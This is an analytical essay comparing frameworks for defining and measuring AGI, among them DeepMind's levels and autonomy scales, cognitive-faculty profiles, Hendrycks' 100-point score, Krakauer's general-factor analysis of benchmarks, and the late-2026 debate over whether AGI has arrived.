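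Describing systems by level doesn't settle other disputes, such as whether AGI must be conscious or able to make coffee, because those requirements aren't higher levels on the same scale.

### Autonomy is a separate choice

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, because what a system can do is distinct from what people let it do alone.

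| Autonomy level | Who does what | Example | AI likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the human does everything | sketching with a pencil | none needed |
| 1: Tool | the human is in full control and automates minor steps | checking grammar | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | the AI does substantial work when asked | summarizing documents | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI |
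| 3: Collaborator | human and AI work as equals | training against a chess program | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | the AI leads and the human gives guidance | advancing scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | the AI is fully autonomous | an autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI, ASI |

"Levels of AGI" says that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. For example, even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, people who are learning to drive or who enjoy driving will need a car they can control. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone.

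Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, illustrate how autonomy can vary while capability stays the same. They imagine one AI agent, with the same model and tools throughout, whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At their lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the middle level, the agent makes the plan, does the work and consults the user about its direction. At the highest level, the user can only watch. They also describe a simple agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs all day without supervision. This example counts against the word "unlocks", because even a very limited system can be highly autonomous if its job is easy enough.

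In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind found the same separation in real products. They scored a Waymo self-driving car 4 out of 5 for autonomy but 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5 got 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality.

Researchers still use the scale from "Levels of AGI", but its labels are easy to confuse with those of later scales. Lassiter and Bent (2026) explain in *Defining AI Agents* that Morris and colleagues name each level after the AI's role, whereas Feng and colleagues name it after the user's. "Consultant" therefore refers to the AI in "Levels of AGI" but to the user in Feng and colleagues' scale.

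Rating autonomy separately from capability is useful for safety because the risk depends on both. Morris and colleagues expect an Expert AGI to make fewer mistakes than an Emerging one but to put more people out of work. They associate full autonomy with misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. A developer worried about misalignment can require human approval for important actions without making the model less capable.

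### Only two columns

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, while the grid has only "narrow" and "general". It puts a program that detects toxic comments in the same cell as Siri, which can set timers, play music and answer questions. They propose five levels of generality above zero:

1. The system masters one task, such as a single game.
2. It masters a group of closely related tasks.
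3. It works across several domains that need different cognitive abilities.
4. It covers the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It covers all of them.

AlphaGo is at level 1 and a Waymo car at level 2, although both would be narrow on the grid. The top two levels also reflect the difference between Morris and colleagues, who say "most", and Hassabis, who says "all".

"Levels of AGI" defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given threshold, so generality can vary by degree. But people use the paper's table, which sorts systems only into narrow and general and handles intermediate cases badly. A system that matched experts on a third of all cognitive tasks and unskilled people on the rest would be much too broad to count as narrow. As a general system, it would be rated Emerging, the same as a chatbot that is mediocre at everything. Morris and colleagues could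 fix this by adding columns, without giving up any of their principles.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's alternative also has a weakness, because it barely specifies how well a system has to perform. They put ChatGPT-3.5 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level of generality. Combining their columns with the percentile rows in "Levels of AGI" would be better than using either scheme alone.

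### Should AGI be the goal at all?

A more basic objection is that researchers shouldn't be aiming for AGI, however well anyone defines it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the term makes people think they share a goal when they don't, and makes political choices look technical. They also think it encourages vague experiments, lets commercial incentives determine the field's aims, excludes many of the people affected, and helps developers call a tool general and put off deciding what it is for. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen by a wider group.

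They credit Morris and colleagues with easing two of these problems. "Levels of AGI" makes disagreements about the term explicit, and standards built around specific risks could do the same for the values behind them. But they think even a careful definition can't remove the hype now surrounding the term, and that setting a single goal for the whole field conflicts with having many goals.

Morris and colleagues can answer part of this. Their grid measures systems, and people can use it without wanting anyone to build AGI. For example, a government that fears mass unemployment has good reason to want to know when Expert AGI is close. And the fallback goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest, supporting and benefiting human beings, is even less specific than AGI.

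The critics are right about hype, however, and the names of the levels make it worse. Every AI system in the general column is labeled "AGI", including chatbots that Morris and colleagues considered about as good as an unskilled person on most tasks. A company can accurately advertise such a chatbot as "Emerging AGI", and customers may overlook the word "Emerging".

### Tasks that people value

The framework avoids LeCun's objection that human intelligence isn't general. Morris and colleagues count tasks that people value, so it doesn't matter that humans can't echolocate or learn a random function. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is inconsistent to call any human-based standard general. That is a fair complaint about the name, but it doesn't affect the ratings. Their argument about finite energy is weaker against the grid, because Competent AGI requires only median skill on most of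 the cognitive tasks that people do.

Limiting the test to tasks that people value raises the question of which people. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that Morris and colleagues set out to create a neutral common language but made value judgements, such as looking beyond economic value and leaving out physical work. They say the exclusion of physical tasks is unexplained, since such tasks are no harder to test than mental ones. Morris and colleagues mention that robots lag behind other AI systems, but that is a poor reason to leave physical skills out, because an ability doesn't become less important when machines are bad at it. Leaving it out also makes AGI easier to reach. A better defence of the framework is that Morris and colleagues are measuring cognition and say so openly.

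The choice of tasks matters more because an AI company wrote the framework. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) gives the framework high marks for its treatment of generality and autonomy, but only partial marks for testability, for specifying the human comparison group and for stability over time. Aguilera Briones also warns that Google DeepMind still has a role in choosing the benchmarks, certifying the results and revising the levels, but finds no evidence that the lab's interests influenced the 2023 ratings. Those ratings placed Google's own Bard and Gemini no higher than ChatGPT. Morris and colleagues declined to write the benchmark themselves, partly because they wanted other organizations and disciplines to help choose the tasks.

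## Measuring a system against human abilities

To rate a system on the 2023 grid, testers must first choose the tasks and decide how many of them it has to pass. Morris and colleagues left both questions open. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything a general system might do. They thought the pass mark would probably be below 100%, because individual people are also better at some tasks than others. They also didn't settle whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

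In March 2026 the lab published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which divides human cognition into ten broad abilities, called cognitive faculties, and proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on each one. Legg and Morris worked on the paper. It offers only a method so far, and the results it illustrates are for three hypothetical systems.

### Ten faculties

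| Faculty | What it covers | One ability within it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in information from the environment | understanding what happens in a video |
| Generation | producing text, speech and actions | operating a computer |
| Attention | focusing on what matters | ignoring distractions |
| Learning | gaining knowledge and skills | learning by watching others |
| Memory | storing and retrieving information over time | remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
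| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | finding the likeliest explanation |
| Metacognition | knowing and controlling one's own thinking | judging how likely an answer is to be right |
| Executive functions | directing thought and action towards goals | planning |
| Problem solving | finding solutions in particular domains | generating new scientific hypotheses |
| Social cognition | interpreting social information and responding to it | working out what someone else believes |

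The first eight are building blocks, while problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. Burnell and colleagues drew the list from psychology and neuroscience and expect to revise it.

Generation includes controlling a body or a robot, although the 2023 paper left out physical tasks. Social cognition includes deception and persuasion, so a higher score isn't always desirable.

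The plan by Burnell and colleagues is also stricter than the "Levels of AGI" grid. Morris and colleagues required a system to reach a given level on "most" tasks, but Burnell and colleagues write that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty clearly can't match the generality of human intelligence. They admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work.

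### From test scores to a profile

The measurement has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", meaning that developers keep them private so that no system has seen the answers in training. They should vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which in the United States means a high-school diploma.
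3. For each faculty, testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. One system falls below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, another beats the median on all ten, and a third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. They don't say which of these would count as AGI.

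Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median on all ten faculties matches at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but far fewer than half of people would probably beat the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Human abilities tend to go together, but if scores were normally distributed and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would still be only one in 11.

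In a sample of 1,000 adults, only about ten people score above the 99th percentile, and they are unlikely to include anyone like Einstein. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability. They considered requiring a system to match the best score in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

Tools make it harder to compare a system with people. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any tools its developers built in, because outsiders often can't separate the parts and users get all of them anyway. The drawback is that improving the software around a model then makes the model seem more intelligent. Tools can also change what a test measures. A system that looks up a historical date online, for example, demonstrates search rather than memory. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*,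 argues for allowing tools anyway, and compares the alternative to testing literate people while forbidding them to write anything down.

This choice can greatly change a result. GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 only with the adapter that preserved its reasoning. Burnell and colleagues would count that score if OpenAI had built the adapter in.

Creativity, which is central to Hassabis's definition, isn't one of the ten faculties. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed it among the things an AGI benchmark should measure. Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone can isolate it objectively, since a creative work has to be new and good, and people disagree about what is good. They would instead measure abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking. That is reasonable for a test with thousands of participants, but a system could do well on all of these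 abilities and never produce a new theory of physics.

### What the hackathon produced

Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests are too patchy for the plan, and that many of the good ones are public. The lab therefore ran a competition with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited the public to design tests of the five abilities where they thought the gaps were largest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants competed for $200,000 in prizes from March 17 to April 16.

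*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, a set of simple games that zxsimon built with a partner and that was one of the winners in the executive-functions track. In some of the games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes. In one game, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, put five days into a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this was "a critical mistake", then decided it had to finish what it had started and kept building. Other games are battles between creatures with hidden strengths and weaknesses. Five people who tried the battles found them trivial, while some leading models struggled.

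nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that a grand prize went to GAUGE, which tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was plainly written by AI, but offers no evidence beyond the forum discussion.

Turn Bench falls well short of a cognitive profile. Five testers aren't a representative sample, and anyone can play the games online, so they may end up in later models' training data. zxsimon also worries that a low score may reflect a bad prompt instead of a missing ability, and that success in a small game may not carry over to real work. The farm example is still useful because it shows a model noticing its error and failing to act on it, a problem that a test of spotting mistakes alone would have missed.

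### Six bars for AGI

Legg defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He says full AGI would cover the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies.

| Bar | Level required | Range required | Who sets the standard |
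|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's minimal AGI | typical human performance | cognitive tasks that people typically do | ordinary people |
| Competent AGI | 50th percentile | most cognitive tasks | adults with the relevant skill |
| Median on all ten | above the 50th percentile | every faculty | adults with at least upper secondary education |
| 99th percentile on all ten | 99th percentile | every faculty | adults with at least upper secondary education |
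| Legg's full AGI | up to exceptional achievements | all of human cognition | the best humans |
| Hassabis's AGI | equal to the best humans | all human cognitive capabilities | the best humans |

Legg's full AGI is close to what Hassabis calls AGI, so the two founders' dates for AGI can differ simply because they define the term differently. They also seem to disagree about when full AGI will arrive. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrived in 2028. Hassabis's October forecast implies 2028 or 2029. Legg may have shortened his estimate since, as Hassabis did.

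Legg wrote on social media that an AGI would outdo the typical person at "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do". In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, Marcus accuses him of lowering the standard by subtly changing the definition the two had publicly discussed a year before. The charge is weak over a longer period, because Morris and colleagues trace nearly the same definition to Legg's work in 2008. But Marcus has reason to want the word "minimal" attached to the term, because someone who hears only that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 could easily imagine a machine with Einstein's abilities.

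### An invented profile

Suppose that testers complete all three stages and obtain the following percentiles for a system. The numbers are invented.

| Faculty | Percentile | Faculty | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 60 | Reasoning | 97 |
| Generation | 90 | Metacognition | 40 |
| Attention | 70 | Executive functions | 65 |
| Learning | 35 | Problem solving | 98 |
| Memory | 95 | Social cognition | 75 |

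The system beats the median on eight of ten faculties but falls short on learning and metacognition. It therefore counts as AGI if the definition requires the median on most faculties, but not if it requires the median on all of them. "Most" is also vague. Morris and colleagues were reluctant to fix a pass mark such as 90%, which the system would miss with eight out of ten. The system doesn't reach the 99th percentile on any faculty, and the profile can't show whether it could write a great symphony.

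Measurement error could also change the result. If each percentile could be off by 15 points in either direction, the system's perception, measured at 60, might be below the median, and its metacognition, measured at 40, might be above it.

This profile does not establish that a system is "Competent AGI", even with "most" as the rule, because the grid compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, while the profile compares it with a broad sample of adults. If a system outperforms 97% of 1,000 adults on a mathematics test, the 30 who did better could include every mathematician in the sample. In that case, the system would be at the 97th percentile in the profile but below Competent on the grid.

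The profile also doesn't show what share of human tasks the system can do. A bookkeeper entering invoices relies mostly on attention and memory, so this system might do that job well. But when the firm changes its software, the same job depends on learning, where the system is weak. Weakness in two faculties out of ten could make the system do badly at far more than a fifth of the tasks that people do, or at far fewer.

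### A score out of 100

A rival scheme gives a single number. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that is at least equal to a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, and his co-authors include Marcus and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They took ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results, and gave each domain 10 points. A system needs all 100 to count as AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models:

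| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These were still the only two scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' project website in August 2026.

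The most informative figures are the two zeros for storing long-term memories. GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total without gaining a point there, and Hassabis still called continual learning an unsolved problem in January 2026. The 57% total alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI and that the rest would come at the same pace. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember yesterday's conversation. The invented profile's average of 72.5 likewise hides its two weak faculties.

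The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have added a point. That suits Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to compare AI with one versatile person rather than, like Hassabis, with the combined best of humanity. But Burnell and colleagues, who cite the scheme, complain that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. Percentiles from a real sample of people would improve on a judgement about what educated adults can do.

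### Do AI test scores share a general factor?

Scoring a system with one number would be easier to justify if a single underlying ability explained how well systems do on all tasks. Psychologists have long debated whether people have such an ability. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores.

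Krakauer, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, looked for a similar factor in AI. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from 2019 to the end of 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. He calculated the weighted combination of the five scores that best captures the differences between models. This one factor explained 90% of the variance.

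Part of that is progress, since newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77% of the variance. He also compared models released close together. The factor explained 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to developers making different choices, such as training some models to reason at length. Seven models per period is very little evidence for a lasting decline. He had only four models from after September 2024, and the second factor that seems to appear among them could be chance.

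Krakauer also reports that most pairs of benchmarks become negatively correlated once he removes the general factor, and he concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another. Most of this effect comes from the arithmetic. Subtracting a model's overall level from its five scores leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model above its own average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, that alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

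The 90% figure supports using one number to rank the models in his sample, but not calling any of them AGI, because a general factor describes how models differ from each other and not how they compare with people. On Krakauer's scale, OpenAI's o1-preview scores 100 only because it was the best of the 19. The method also can't detect failures that every model shares. If no model can store a long-term memory, they all score zero on that ability, which leaves no differences to explain, and the general factor looks as strong as before, whereas a cognitive profile would show the gap.

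### Has AGI arrived?

As of late 2026, whether AI systems count as AGI depends on which level is required. The chatbots of 2023 were already Emerging AGI. Competent AGI is the highest level that current systems have plausibly reached. The best evidence is Claude's range, which includes writing letters and working on the Riemann hypothesis, and GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar environments. This is also the best support for the claim, made by Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang in September, that AGI had arrived. The evidence is still incomplete, because Competent AGI covers most cognitive tasks and a proof of a famous theorem counts only towards mathematics.

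Legg replied that month that it was too early to declare AGI, which fits his own definition. Minimal AGI requires only ordinary ability, but with few gaps, and Legg acknowledged in the essay he signed in September that current systems still fail at some basic tasks. Brockman could answer that people also fail at basic tasks and that "virtually all" allows a few exceptions. That would be a good answer if the systems' failures were isolated, but a poor one if they include learning from experience, which nearly everyone has to do when starting a new job.

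On the public evidence, no system has yet reached Legg's full AGI or Hassabis's AGI. Both require a system that can invent, and human researchers still directed the work in November that came closest to new physical theory.

The argument over minimal AGI would be easier to settle. Testers could give a system and a group of new employees the same unfamiliar job, correct their mistakes in the same way, and compare their work after six months.
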